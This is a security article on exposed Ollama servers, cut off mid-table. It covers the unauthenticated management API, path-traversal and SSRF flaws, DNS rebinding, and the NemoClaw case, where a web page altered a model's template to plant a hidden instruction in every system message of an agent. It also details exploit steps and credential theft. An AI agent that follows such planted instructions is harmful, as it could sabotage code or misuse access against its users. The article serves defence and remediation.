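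A matching hash doesn't show that a file is safe, because a hostile registry supplies both the manifest and the files and can list the correct hash of a malicious file. Oligo's "model poisoning" finding, which Ollama's maintainers disputed in 2024, was about Ollama accepting such files in normal operation.

Hugging Face generates a manifest for each model, so the manifest may not come from the model's publisher. A thread on its forum, *Site problem for ollama pull*, suggests inspecting the manifest separately from the original files when a pull goes wrong.

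Registries can also redirect a download to another machine. *How to Troubleshoot Slow `ollama pull` Model Downloads* (2026) includes a log of Ollama's own registry redirecting a request for part of Gemma 4 to Cloudflare's storage service. Ollama therefore can't refuse every redirect to another host without breaking ordinary downloads.

### Probllama, a hash used as a file path

In 2024, the security company Wiz found that an attacker could take over an Ollama server through a manifest from a malicious registry. Wiz's *Probllama* describes the flaw, CVE-2024-37032, which Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34.

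The server names each blob's file after the hash in the manifest. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. According to *CVE-2024-37032* (2024), a record published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, Ollama didn't check for this format before building the file path. A registry could therefore replace the hash with a path that led outside the model folder, and the server would write the downloaded file there.

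Wiz researchers used the missing check to run their own code on the server. They made the server save a program to disk and overwrite a system file so that new processes would load that program. They then sent a chat request, which caused Ollama to start a new process. The missing check also let an attacker read files outside the model folder by planting a manifest that made the push endpoint send them.

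The flaw was most dangerous in Ollama's Docker image, where the server ran as `root` and accepted connections from other machines by default. The image runs the server in a container, whose partial isolation from the rest of the machine can limit the damage, but LeakIX warns that attackers can often get from an exposed Ollama container to the host through shared folders or extra privileges.

Ollama committed a fix about four hours after Wiz reported the flaw on 5 May 2024, and released it three days later. Wiz published the details on 24 June.

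A program should check a name from outside before using it as a file path. Defining what a valid name looks like is safer than listing forbidden patterns, since there are many ways to write a path. For example, a name that must be exactly 64 letters and digits can't contain the dots and slashes needed to leave a folder.

Every part of the program that builds such a path needs the same check. OSV's *CVE-2026-7020* describes a similar mistake in the separate code that transfers tensor models, whose weights are split into individual tensor layers. The record lists releases up to 0.20.2 as affected and scores the severity at only 2.9, partly because the attack is difficult. OSV's *GO-2026-5750*, which appears to cover the same flaw, lists no fixed version.

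### How a pull reaches internal services

A pull can also make the server contact machines that the attacker can't reach directly. In the simplest form of this SSRF attack, which needs no bug, the caller puts an internal address and port in the model's name, and the server tries to fetch a manifest from there. Zenity Labs expects that attackers could use the resulting errors to map an internal network, because a refused connection produces a different error from a timeout or a reply that isn't a manifest.

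But the caller can't choose the full address this way, because the server requests a manifest at a path beginning with `/v2/`, where most internal services have nothing useful. An attacker's registry can get around this restriction by returning a valid manifest, then redirecting the blob request to any internal address and path. A filter that looks for internal addresses in model names would miss this, because the name contains only the registry's public address.

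The most valuable target is the cloud metadata service, which a virtual machine can usually query at `169.254.169.254` for information about itself. The inference server can reach this address even though outsiders can't. If the owner has allowed the machine to use other cloud services, such as file storage, the response may include temporary credentials for them. An attacker who obtains these credentials can use them from another computer until they expire, and may reach data that was never on the inference server.

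Some metadata services protect against this. The newer version of AWS's service requires a token that the caller must request first, while Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure require a special header. A plain redirected download request has neither, so the attack works mainly against services that answer simple requests, such as AWS's older version. Databases and administration pages that trust every connection from the local machine are also possible targets.

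Two CVEs from 2026 describe this kind of redirect:

| | CVE-2026-5530 | CVE-2026-85180 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 5 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Affected code | Ordinary model downloads | Downloads of tensor models |
| Versions listed as affected | Up to 0.18.1 | 0.30.0 to 0.33.2 |
| First fixed version | Not confirmed | 0.34.2, according to a comparison of the source code |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 5.3 | 8.7 |

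According to the original CVE-2026-5530 report submitted to VulDB, Ollama followed the redirect and saved the internal service's reply as a blob. The attacker could then retrieve the reply by pushing the model to their own registry. The reporter confirmed the flaw in versions 0.13.5 and 0.18.1.

That would let an attacker read internal data, but the report doesn't explain how the reply gets past the server's hash check. The server should reject a blob that doesn't match the hash in the manifest, and an attacker can't know the hash of a secret reply in advance. Several similar entries on huntr call the problem "blind" SSRF, meaning the attacker can trigger a request but can't see the reply.

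According to *CVE-2026-85180 lets Ollama model pulls reach internal hosts*, the person who reported the vulnerability showed that an Ollama container repeatedly contacted an internal test service. This proves that the redirect worked but, again, not that an attacker could read the reply. The security company VulnCheck nevertheless assumes a high impact on confidentiality in its advisory.

The difference between the two scores is therefore a poor guide to which flaw is worse. Tenable's *CVE-2026-5530* (2026) includes an older type of CVSS score for the first flaw, calculated as if the attacker had to log in, although Ollama's API requires no login. It is safer to treat both flaws as serious on an exposed server.

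### Which releases fix the redirects

For CVE-2026-85180, owners should update Ollama to at least 0.34.2. The official affected range ends at 0.33.2, but *CVE-2026-85180 lets Ollama model pulls reach internal hosts* reports that the source code of 0.34.1 still accepted redirects without checking their destination. Version 0.34.2 added the check for tensor models.

It is less clear whether CVE-2026-5530 has been fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5530* (2026) gives no fixed version and notes that Ollama didn't respond to the disclosure. Zenity Labs also found no patch. But the article on CVE-2026-85180 describes an earlier fix that stops ordinary downloads from following redirects to a different host.

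Stopping at the redirect may not be a complete fix. Ollama's own registry redirects downloads to another host, so the server must still have some way to use the new address. According to the VulDB report, the flaw is that Ollama takes the address from the redirect and downloads from it without checking whether it is internal. Stopping therefore helps only if the program also checks the destination before continuing.

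The upper limit of 0.18.1 doesn't show that later releases are fixed either, since that was the latest stable release when the reporter tested it. Releases from 0.40 on may well have a fix, but until someone confirms one, owners should also block the server's access to metadata and other internal addresses.

### Login tokens sent to the wrong registry

A malicious registry can also steal login tokens during a pull, through the flaw recorded in NVD's *CVE-2025-51471 Detail*.

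The malicious registry directs the server to Ollama's real token service, which issues a valid token after the server identifies itself with its own key. The server then repeats its original request to the malicious registry with the token attached, so the attacker receives a token meant for `registry.ollama.ai`.

Mend.io recommends version 0.14.3, but the Go Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) lists every version as affected, with no known fix. That entry is from July 2025 and may be out of date. Anyone who updates to 0.34.2 because of the redirect flaw will also have a newer version than Mend.io recommends.

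### Replacing a model under its own name

An attacker can also alter a model without exploiting any of these flaws, because the create endpoint is meant for building variants. In an example from the software vendor Future AGI, a five-line file turns Llama 3.3 into an assistant for engineers who maintain online services. The file names the base model, adds a system prompt and changes three settings. Such a file can also include a different prompt template or an adapter, which is a set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour.

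The caller can give the variant a name already in use. Since the name only points to a manifest, saving a new manifest under it replaces the old model, as happens whenever an owner edits a system prompt and rebuilds a model. An attacker can also pull or build an altered model under a different name, then use the copy endpoint to copy it to the trusted name. Even if a release refused to overwrite existing models, the attacker could delete the original first.

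Suppose the research group's colleagues use its model to translate invoices. A stranger rebuilds the model from the existing weights and adds an instruction to replace bank account numbers. The translations otherwise look normal because the weights haven't changed.

The colleagues' application keeps working because it requests the model by name, and the reply has the same format and model name as before. The list of models shows a new hash, which an application could compare with the hash of the approved version. This takes a separate request because a chat request has no field for the expected hash, and an attacker could still replace the model between the check and the next chat.

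A changed system prompt affects only applications that don't send their own, because an application's system prompt overrides the one stored with the model. A changed template is harder to avoid. The template determines how the server combines the system prompt, earlier messages and the user's question into the text that the model processes. An instruction in the template can therefore enter every prompt, even if the application supplies its own system prompt.

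For some newer models, Ollama builds the prompt with internal code called a renderer instead of a template, so changing the template may have no effect. An attacker could still replace such a model with one that uses a template or has different weights.

The possible damage depends on how people use the model. Someone reading a chat may notice a strange answer, but a coding agent might act on it by changing files or running commands. *CVE-2025-63389 Public Disclosure* (Cristliu, 2026) lists model poisoning and code execution as possible results of open management endpoints. It doesn't demonstrate either, so it is better evidence that attackers can access the endpoints than that they can carry out a takeover.

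### Full disks, deleted models and crashes

Anyone who can send pull requests can fill the server's disk with public models. At 1 Gbit/s, downloading one terabyte takes at least 2 hours 13 minutes. The files can come from Ollama's own registry, so the attacker needs no storage and very little bandwidth. A full disk can also stop other programs on the machine, for example by preventing a database from saving new records.

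One request deletes a model, and applications that depend on it stop working. The owner can download a public model again but may permanently lose a fine-tuned model that has no backup.

Attackers can also stop the server by exploiting bugs. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in the download code that lets an attacker disrupt the service without logging in. The organisation reported the flaw to Ollama in May 2025 and published it more than 13 months later, recommending restricted access as the only useful protection. huntr also lists more than 20 crash reports from early 2026, some involving malicious registry replies, but marks most of the reports as duplicates.

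### Which harms need a bug

Security engineers distinguish between harm to confidentiality (someone reads private data), integrity (someone changes data or behaviour) and availability (a service stops working). The management endpoints can cause all three without a software bug:

| What the attacker does | Main harm | Needs a bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes a private model to another registry | Confidentiality | No |
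| Maps the internal network through pull errors | Confidentiality | No |
| Redirects a download to an internal service | Confidentiality, if the attacker can read the reply | Yes |
| Obtains a login token through a malicious registry | Confidentiality, and integrity if the token allows publishing | Yes |
| Replaces a trusted model | Integrity | No |
| Writes files outside the model folder | All three | Yes |
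| Deletes models or fills the disk | Availability | No |
| Crashes the server with malformed data | Availability | Yes |

An update can fix the bugs, but the other attacks use the endpoints as intended. To prevent those, the owner has to restrict who can use the endpoints or where the server can connect.

NVD's *CVE-2025-63389 Detail* describes the missing login as an "authentication bypass" flaw that allows unauthorised model management in versions up to 0.12.3. "Bypass" is misleading because the local API has no login to get around. The version limit is also misleading, because later releases don't require a login either.

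## How outsiders reach a server that was meant to be local

Ollama's local API has no login, so anyone who can connect to its port can upload, replace and push models. Who can connect depends first on the bind address, the network address the server listens on.

A computer usually has several network addresses at once. Only programs on the same machine can reach its loopback address. Its other addresses may belong to a Wi-Fi or cable connection, a VPN, or a virtual network for containers. A server can listen on one of these addresses or on all of them:

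| Bind address | Who can try to connect |
|---|---|
| `127.0.0.1` (IPv4) or `::1` (IPv6) | Programs on the same machine |
| One specific address, such as `192.168.1.20` | Anyone who can reach that address |
| `0.0.0.0` | Anyone who can reach any of the computer's IPv4 addresses |
| `::` | Anyone who can reach any of its IPv6 addresses, and often its IPv4 addresses too |

### Why sources disagree about Ollama's default

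Cyera wrote in its Bleeding Llama advisory that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. But Red Hat says on its page about the same flaw that default deployments listen only on localhost, and Ollama's *FAQ* gives the default as `127.0.0.1`, port 11434.

The disagreement comes from two ways of installing Ollama. A native installation listens on `127.0.0.1`. According to the setup guide *Ollama in Docker Compose with GPU and Persistent Model Storage*, the official container image instead sets `OLLAMA_HOST`, the variable that holds the bind address, to `0.0.0.0:11434`. Wiz also describes `0.0.0.0` as the default for Docker deployments.

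The image needs this setting because a container has its own loopback address, separate from that of the host machine. If Ollama listened only on the container's loopback address, Docker couldn't forward requests to it. Listening on `0.0.0.0` inside a container exposes the server to the outside only if the owner also publishes the port, which makes Docker forward a port on the host to the container. But the command that Ollama gives for starting the image includes `-p 11434:11434`, which publishes the port on every address the host has.

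Cyera's statement is therefore correct for people who start the container with Ollama's own command, but not for native installations. Container installations are fairly common, since Cyera cites 100 million downloads of the image, although automated systems may account for many of them.

### How a local server ends up on the network

Outsiders can reach the server most directly when its operator sets `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0`, usually so that a second computer or a container can use the model. Ollama's FAQ uses this value in its examples for macOS and Linux, but its short answer on exposing the server to a network doesn't mention that the API has no login. On Linux, the setting is stored in the service's configuration and survives a restart, so someone who opens the port for a short test has to remember to close it.

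Setting Ollama to listen on `0.0.0.0`, an IPv4 address, can open it to IPv6 connections as well. Drupal's *How to set up a provider* starts Ollama with this value, and the list of open ports then shows `:::11434`, meaning port 11434 on every IPv6 address the machine has. Devices on a home network usually share one public IPv4 address, and the router drops unexpected connections because it has no device to send them to. With IPv6, each device can have its own public address, so the owner depends on the router's firewall to block those connections.

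Rented cloud machines usually sit behind a firewall that the provider runs and the customer configures. Customers often add a rule that opens a port to fix a connection problem. If the rule allows traffic to port 11434 from `0.0.0.0/0`, which means any source address, the firewall lets in traffic from the whole internet. Allowing only the office's address would fix the same problem.

### Why a firewall rule may not cover Docker

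Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls publishing a port "insecure by default". Unless the owner names a host address, Docker opens the port on all of the host's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses.

When Docker publishes port 11434, strangers can use it even if ufw, the firewall management tool that ships with Debian and Ubuntu, lists it as blocked. The rules that ufw manages filter packets addressed to the host itself. When a packet arrives for a published port, Docker's rules first change its destination to the container's address, and Linux then forwards it to the container without passing it through ufw's rules. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* therefore describes Docker and ufw as incompatible.

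Docker provides a separate list, called `DOCKER-USER`, for the owner's rules. Linux applies these before Docker's rules for forwarded traffic, but after changing the traffic's destination. Docker warns that they therefore normally match the container's port, not the host's. If an owner publishes Ollama on host port 8080, a rule in this list that blocks 8080 would have no effect, and the owner would have to block the container's port, 11434, instead. A cloud provider's firewall doesn't have this problem, because it filters traffic before it reaches the machine.

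Containers can also use the host's network directly. Docker creates no firewall rules for them, so ufw works as usual. But the image's `0.0.0.0` setting then makes the server listen on all of the host's addresses, even if the owner publishes no port.

### Tunnels and forwarding proxies

A server can be public even though it listens only on `127.0.0.1`. A tunnel program on the same machine opens an outbound connection to a relay service, which provides a public address and sends incoming requests back through that connection. Localtonet, which sells such a service, advertises that it needs no open router port, public IP address or firewall change. A company's firewall therefore may not stop an employee from publishing a server by accident. A reverse proxy that forwards every request also exposes a server that listens only locally.

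Every web request contains a Host header, which holds the name the client used for the server. A loopback Ollama server rejects requests whose Host header isn't a local name. Pinggy's *Sharing Ollama API from localhost* (2026) and the nginx, ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel examples in Ollama's FAQ get around this by rewriting the header to `localhost:11434`, so requests from the internet arrive with the same Host header as local ones. None of the examples adds a login, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reminds owners that they have to add one themselves.

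### How a web page reaches a local server

DNS rebinding lets an attacker reach a server through a browser on the same machine, without any open port on the router. A web page's script runs on the visitor's computer, so it can send requests to `127.0.0.1`. Browsers limit this with the same-origin policy, which normally prevents a script from reading replies from another origin (a combination of protocol, host name and port). The policy compares host names, not the IP addresses they resolve to, and a domain's owner can change its IP address at any time.

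The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker points a domain at their own web server, which uses port 11434 like Ollama. The victim opens a page there.
2. The attacker changes the domain's address to `127.0.0.1`.
3. The page's script sends another request to the same domain and port. The browser looks up the domain again and connects to the victim's own Ollama server.
4. The name and port haven't changed, so the browser lets the script read the reply and send further requests.

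In *Technical Advisory*, a report from the security company NCC Group, Doussot (2024) found that the switch can take as little as three seconds. A firewall at the edge of the network doesn't help, because the requests to Ollama never leave the victim's machine.

*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes in detail Ollama's two checks against hostile pages. The Host check accepts only the machine's own name and other local names, such as `localhost` or names ending in `.local`. The origin check reads the Origin header, where the browser names the site a request comes from. The check passes if that site is on Ollama's list of permitted origins, the header is missing, or the site matches the Host header.

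| Request | Host header | Origin header | Ollama on `127.0.0.1` | Ollama on `0.0.0.0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a program on the same machine | `localhost:11434` | None | Accepted | Accepted |
| From a hostile page to `localhost` | `localhost:11434` | Attacker's domain | Origin check rejects it | Origin check rejects it |
| From a hostile page after rebinding | Attacker's domain | Attacker's domain | Host check rejects it | Accepted |

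After DNS rebinding, the Origin and Host headers both contain the attacker's domain, so they match and only the Host check can stop the request. But Ollama skips that check when it listens on an address other than loopback, probably because people can reach a network server under many names and Ollama has no list of the legitimate ones. Setting `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0` can therefore expose a laptop to web pages even if no other machine can connect to it.

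Owners can permit more origins with the `OLLAMA_ORIGINS` variable. The FAQ shows how to admit every browser extension, which gives each installed extension access to the API. If an owner admits every website, ordinary pages can use the API without DNS rebinding.

Browser makers are also working on restrictions. MDN's *Permissions-Policy* documents an experimental header that lets a website stop its own pages from contacting loopback addresses. This could protect visitors to an honest site that includes third-party code, but an attacker's site would leave the header out.

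### The 2024 flaw behind the Host check

Ollama introduced the Host check in response to CVE-2024-28224, a flaw that Doussot reported on 8 March 2024. Before version 0.1.29, rebinding worked even against a server on the default loopback address. In Doussot's demonstration, a web page made Ollama build a model that included a file from the victim's disk, then push the model to a registry he controlled. The registry reported that it already had the model's large weights, so the server didn't upload them and the theft needed very little bandwidth.

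Ollama fixed the flaw in its public code on the day of the report and released the fix on 14 March. NCC Group published its advisory on 8 April.

NCC Group had recommended the Host check for services on loopback addresses and authentication for services on any network interface. It also suggested encrypting local connections with TLS, because a browser would then require a certificate for the attacker's domain, which the local server doesn't have. Ollama adopted the Host check for loopback addresses but still requires no login, so a server that listens beyond loopback has neither protection.

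### The NemoClaw case

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*. The agent runs in a sandbox that restricts its access to files, the network and other programs. Its model can run on the same computer through Ollama.

NemoClaw's sandbox runs in a Docker container, which normally can't reach a server on the host's loopback address, so NemoClaw started Ollama on `0.0.0.0`. It then showed the user the message "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which was true but omitted that the server was also listening on all the computer's other addresses.

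Itach and Luz of Oasis Security reported on 25 August that any device on the same network could use NemoClaw's Ollama server directly, and that a web page could use it through DNS rebinding. The page could read system prompts, templates and the names of all installed models. It could also obtain the computer's name and public key, or the owner's username if the server was signed in to Ollama's cloud service. Every management endpoint was open, so the page could delete models or push them under the victim's account.

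The researchers demonstrated the attack by altering the agent's model. OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, so they changed the template instead of the stored prompt, keeping the original formatting and adding an instruction to every system message. They gave the agent the same prompt before and after opening the malicious page, and only the second answer contained the marker specified in the hidden instruction. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), Luz tested the full attack on macOS with Firefox, so it may not work the same way in other browsers.

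Itach and Luz write that the agent can't detect such a change, although an owner can compare the model's hash with a clean copy's. The sandbox couldn't prevent the attack because Ollama ran outside it. It would still limit what a manipulated agent could do to the laptop's files, but companies often give agents access to shared code, internal services and communication tools. A hidden instruction could make the agent misuse that access, for example by writing code with a deliberate security hole.

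According to Luz, NVIDIA fixed the problem on macOS and Linux in NemoClaw 0.0.35. On these systems, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama on `127.0.0.1`, which restores the Host check, and the container connects through a proxy that requires a token. The setup also restarts any Ollama server already listening on a wider address. For Windows, version 0.0.34 had added only a warning. As of August, NemoClaw still used `0.0.0.0` without a login when Ollama ran directly on Windows.

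eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected. That leaves the versions between 0.0.25 and 0.0.35 in doubt, so owners should update to at least 0.0.35. Nobody had reported real attacks by the time Oasis published its findings.

The official description of CVE-2026-65105 covers less than the researchers demonstrated. OpenCVE's *Unauthenticated Access to NVIDIA NemoClaw Inference Service* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.1 and mentions only Linux, information disclosure and denial of service. According to the breakdown in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), this score assumes an attacker on a neighbouring network who can't change any data. The demonstrated attack needed only a web page and changed a model. That attack would score at most 8.8, which is still "high". An owner who reads the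 official description might think a laptop on a trusted network is safe, which is a more serious problem than the difference in score.

### Restricting who can connect

Owners can limit connections in several ways, listed here roughly from narrowest to widest. "Rebinding may work" means that Ollama skips its Host check in that setup, so a web page may gain access to the server through a browser that can reach it.

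| Restriction | Other users of the machine | Other containers | Browser on the machine | Other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native server on `127.0.0.1` | Can connect | Usually can't connect | Host check stops rebinding | Can't connect |
| Unix socket | Need file permission | Need access to the socket file | Can't connect | Can't connect |
| Private container network, no published port | Can connect on Linux | Can connect from the same network | Rebinding may work on Linux | Can't connect |
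| Container port published on `127.0.0.1` | Can connect | Can connect from the same network | Rebinding may work | Can't connect, from Docker 28.0.0 |
| Native server on a VPN address | Can connect | Often can connect | Rebinding may work | Can connect through the VPN |
| Server on all addresses, with firewall rules | Can connect | Depends on the rules | Rebinding may work | Can connect if the rules allow it |

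Loopback is the best choice if only native programs on one computer use the model. The owner gets it by leaving `OLLAMA_HOST` unset. On a shared computer, any user can still delete or push another user's models, and so can malware running under any account. The Hacker News notes that containers can also connect with Docker Desktop on WSL, which runs Linux programs on Windows, because the name `host.docker.internal` lets them reach the host's loopback address.

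**A Unix socket** is a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Web pages can't connect to it, and file permissions can restrict it to a single account. But *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* describes `OLLAMA_HOST` as an IP address and port, so Unix sockets are mainly an option for other inference servers.

**A private container network** suits a server used only by other containers, such as one running a chat interface. TechSparx's *Self-hosting Ollama, in Docker, to support Local AI features* treats publishing the port as optional for this reason. Docker blocks outside connections to unpublished ports, but the host and every container on the same network can still connect. An attacker who takes over the chat interface can therefore also reach the management endpoints, so only containers that need the model should share its network.

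**Publishing the port on `127.0.0.1`**, with `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead of `-p 11434:11434`, lets programs on the host use a server in a container. Docker versions before 28.0.0 still let machines on the same local network segment reach a port published this way. Owners can also make `127.0.0.1` the default for published ports, but services in Docker's Swarm mode ignore that default and listen on every address.

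This setting keeps other machines out, but it probably doesn't stop DNS rebinding. Ollama still listens on `0.0.0.0` inside the container, so it likely skips the Host check, as it did in the NemoClaw case. Itach and Luz didn't test the container image, but it meets the conditions for their attack because a browser on the host can reach the port and nothing rejects the attacker's domain. A native server on `127.0.0.1` is safer against DNS rebinding. Owners who need the container can add a proxy that checks the Host header or requires a login.

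**A VPN address** is useful when a few people need the server from other places. A VPN connects selected devices over an encrypted private network and gives each one an extra address. If Ollama listens only on the server's VPN address, people on the same office Wi-Fi can't connect unless they are also on the VPN. By default, however, every device on the VPN can use the whole API, so an attacker can steal or replace a model through one infected laptop. Ollama can't listen on the VPN address until the VPN has started.

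**Host firewall rules** can limit connections to certain source addresses when the server has to listen more widely. They are easy to get wrong because the owner has to cover both IPv4 and IPv6 and put rules for published container ports in the `DOCKER-USER` chain. They also don't protect against an attacker who controls a permitted machine. Even if that machine is uninfected, a web page open on it could use DNS rebinding to reach the server's address on the local network.

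### Checking the binding

An owner can start by listing the machine's listening ports. On Linux, `ss -ltnp` shows the address and program for each port; on macOS, `lsof -nP -iTCP:11434 -sTCP:LISTEN` does the same for Ollama's port. On Windows, `netstat -ano` lists the addresses with each program's process ID. An entry of `127.0.0.1:11434` means the server accepts connections only from the same machine, while `0.0.0.0:11434`, `*:11434` or `:::11434` means it listens on every address. For a container, `docker ps` shows the published host address to the left of the arrow. A listing from inside the container is less useful because it shows `0.0.0.0` even when the published port is restricted.

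A request with an invented name shows whether the Host check is active:

```bash
curl -i -H "Host: test.example" http://127.0.0.1:11434/api/tags
```

If Ollama rejects the request, the check works. If it returns a list of models, the server is probably open to DNS rebinding.

These local tests don't show what routers and outside firewalls let through. Cornelißen suggests requesting the model list from another network, for example over a phone's hotspot with any VPN switched off:

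```bash
curl -m 5 http://PUBLIC-IP:11434/api/tags
```

A reply that contains `models` means the API is open, even if the list is empty. A timeout shows only that the server didn't answer at this address and port, so the owner should repeat the test with the machine's IPv6 address and any domain, proxy or tunnel that might lead to it. A test from another computer on the local network shows whether devices there can connect. People should run these tests only on servers they are responsible for.

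A later change to the configuration can reopen the port, so organizations with many machines may prefer continuous monitoring. Elastic's detection rule *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* runs every five minutes and reports when Ollama accepts a connection from an external address. It would probably miss a tunnel, because the tunnel program connects to Ollama from the same machine. To find tunnels, owners have to check which programs are running and which outbound connections stay open.

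## How many servers are exposed, what was done to them, and how to check one

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to about 300,000, mainly because researchers counted different things. The largest figure comes from Cyera, which doesn't explain how it counted. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. LeakIX found 12,269 that required no login. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers on a single day, according to Cornelißen.

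In September 2025, Cisco's security group Talos found 1,139 Ollama servers on Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, and the same query returned more than 25,000 in April 2026, according to insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*.

Two wider counts cover many kinds of AI software. Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Censys counted 267,915 servers (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*).

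| Who counted | When | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | Ollama servers in Shodan's index | 1,139 |
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers in Shodan's index | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Ollama servers on the public internet | About 300,000 |
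| Censys | July 2026 | Servers with AI-related software of many kinds | 267,915 |
| Mysterium VPN | Reported in September 2026 | AI endpoints of several kinds | 36,769 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers on one day | 7,675 |

### Why the counts differ

SentinelOne's total is cumulative, so a host that was online for an afternoon counts as much as one that ran all year. In the data, 36% of the hosts appeared exactly once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. A cumulative total can also count the same machine several times, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses.

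The same data give a rough daily figure:

7,230,000 observations ÷ 293 days ≈ 24,700 observations per day

If the scan recorded each reachable host about once a day, roughly 25,000 were reachable on an average day, a seventh of the cumulative total. The assumption seems reasonable because the scan recorded the 23,000 persistent hosts an average of about 240 times each over the 293 days.

A scan may count servers that a stranger can't use. Intruder, another security company, found that 1,652 of more than 5,200 exposed Ollama APIs, or about 32%, had no authentication. Some of the others may have been behind a proxy that required a login. LeakIX counted only servers without a login, which probably explains part of the gap between its figure and Shodan's.

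Some exposed servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers run to record what attackers do to servers that look badly configured. Rapid7 warns that exposure counts should leave out likely decoys, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*.

But scans miss some exposed servers. A scan of IPv4 addresses won't find a server that is public only over IPv6, and it may miss one behind a tunnel's domain name. No internet scan can find a laptop that a web page reaches through DNS rebinding, or an office server that every employee can use.

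These figures don't clearly show whether the problem is growing. The Shodan count rose 22-fold in seven months, but insecurestack attributes some of this, though probably not all, to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. Censys's wider count rose 63% in nine months, but 113,926 of the servers it counted run n8n, a workflow automation platform, so the rise is weak evidence about Ollama. Rapid7 found fewer servers in November than LeakIX had in February, but this may only reflect different methods.

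Most of this evidence fits a range of about 7,000 to 25,000 Ollama servers that a stranger could use on a given day. Cyera's 300,000 is probably far too high for a single day, although it could be a fair estimate of how many were exposed at some point.

Warning all of these owners would be difficult. About 32% of the hosts SentinelOne found were at the largest cloud providers, and another 32% were on telecom and home networks. SentinelOne couldn't classify the network of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. A cloud provider can contact a customer or switch off a machine, but often nobody has comparable control over a server in someone's home.

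### What Rapid7 found in the model lists

Rapid7's November scan also looked for signs that strangers had used the servers. It read each server's list of models but sent no prompts. On 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%), the list contained names that Rapid7 interpreted as traces of outsiders. Cornelißen gives the main types:

| Trace in the model list | Servers | Share of all 7,675 |
|---|---|---|
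| Markers such as `zzvitals-beacon` or `verif_sys` | 3,091 | 40% |
| Models from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 | 24% |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 | 22% |
| `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` and `claude-3-opus` together | 1,190 | 16% |
| Encoded file paths | 55 | 0.7% |

The rows add up to more than 4,209 because one server can have several traces.

The markers look like the work of people who test thousands of servers automatically. Someone who adds a model with a distinctive name can then check the server's model list to see whether the request worked. Some names contain the server's IP address, which probably helps the tester track which server responded. Several markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had either not looked at the list for five months or not recognised what they saw.

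Registries normally have domain names, so a bare IP address in a model's name is unusual. Free tunnels and temporary registries such as `ttl.sh` suit someone who needs a registry briefly and doesn't want to be identified.

The models called `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` and `claude-3-opus` can't be the real ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never released them for download. They are presumably small open models that were renamed. This is a weaker trace than the others, since an owner might rename a model to work with a program written for OpenAI's service. But the same three names appear on 1,190 servers, which suggests a shared script.

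The 55 servers with encoded file paths are the most worrying. The paths pointed to password files, environment variables, AWS settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. Ransomfeed reports that some also pointed to places where an attacker could install a program that survives a restart. The names resemble attempts to exploit Probllama, the file-path flaw from 2024.

Rapid7 also found at least one cloud model listed on 79% of the servers, or roughly 6,000. Strangers can use these models at the owner's expense only if the server is signed in, and a listing doesn't prove that it is. Rapid7 found no successful abuse of a subscription.

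Another 28% of the servers had embedding models, which turn text into vectors for searching. Rapid7 suspects many of these servers belong to systems that look up passages in internal documents and add them to prompts. An intruder on such a server might see parts of those documents.

### What the traces prove

A marker proves that the server carried out a stranger's request to add or rename a model. If the server downloaded a model from a stranger's address, it could also connect to that address. Stealing a model through push requires a server that accepts a stranger's requests and can connect to the stranger's address, so most of these servers would probably have sent out a model if a stranger had requested it.

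A bare IP address in a model's name doesn't by itself show which way the data went. Cornelißen describes these models as downloads. That is probably right for most of them, but a few could be left over from uploads, because a thief who copies a model to a new name before pushing it leaves the same kind of entry.

The traces don't prove that anyone read a file or stole a model. A file path in a name shows what someone was looking for, but Rapid7 didn't know whether those 55 servers ran a version with the Probllama flaw. LeakIX estimated in February that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it counted were vulnerable, or roughly 8%. If the same share applied to the 55 servers, four or five would have been vulnerable, though the number could be higher if attackers deliberately chose vulnerable servers.

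### What attackers do to decoy servers

Honeypots record the requests sent to them, which a scan of model lists can't do. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. Over four weeks from late October, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
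|---|---|---|
| Listing models and checking versions or health | 76.5% | 9,853 |
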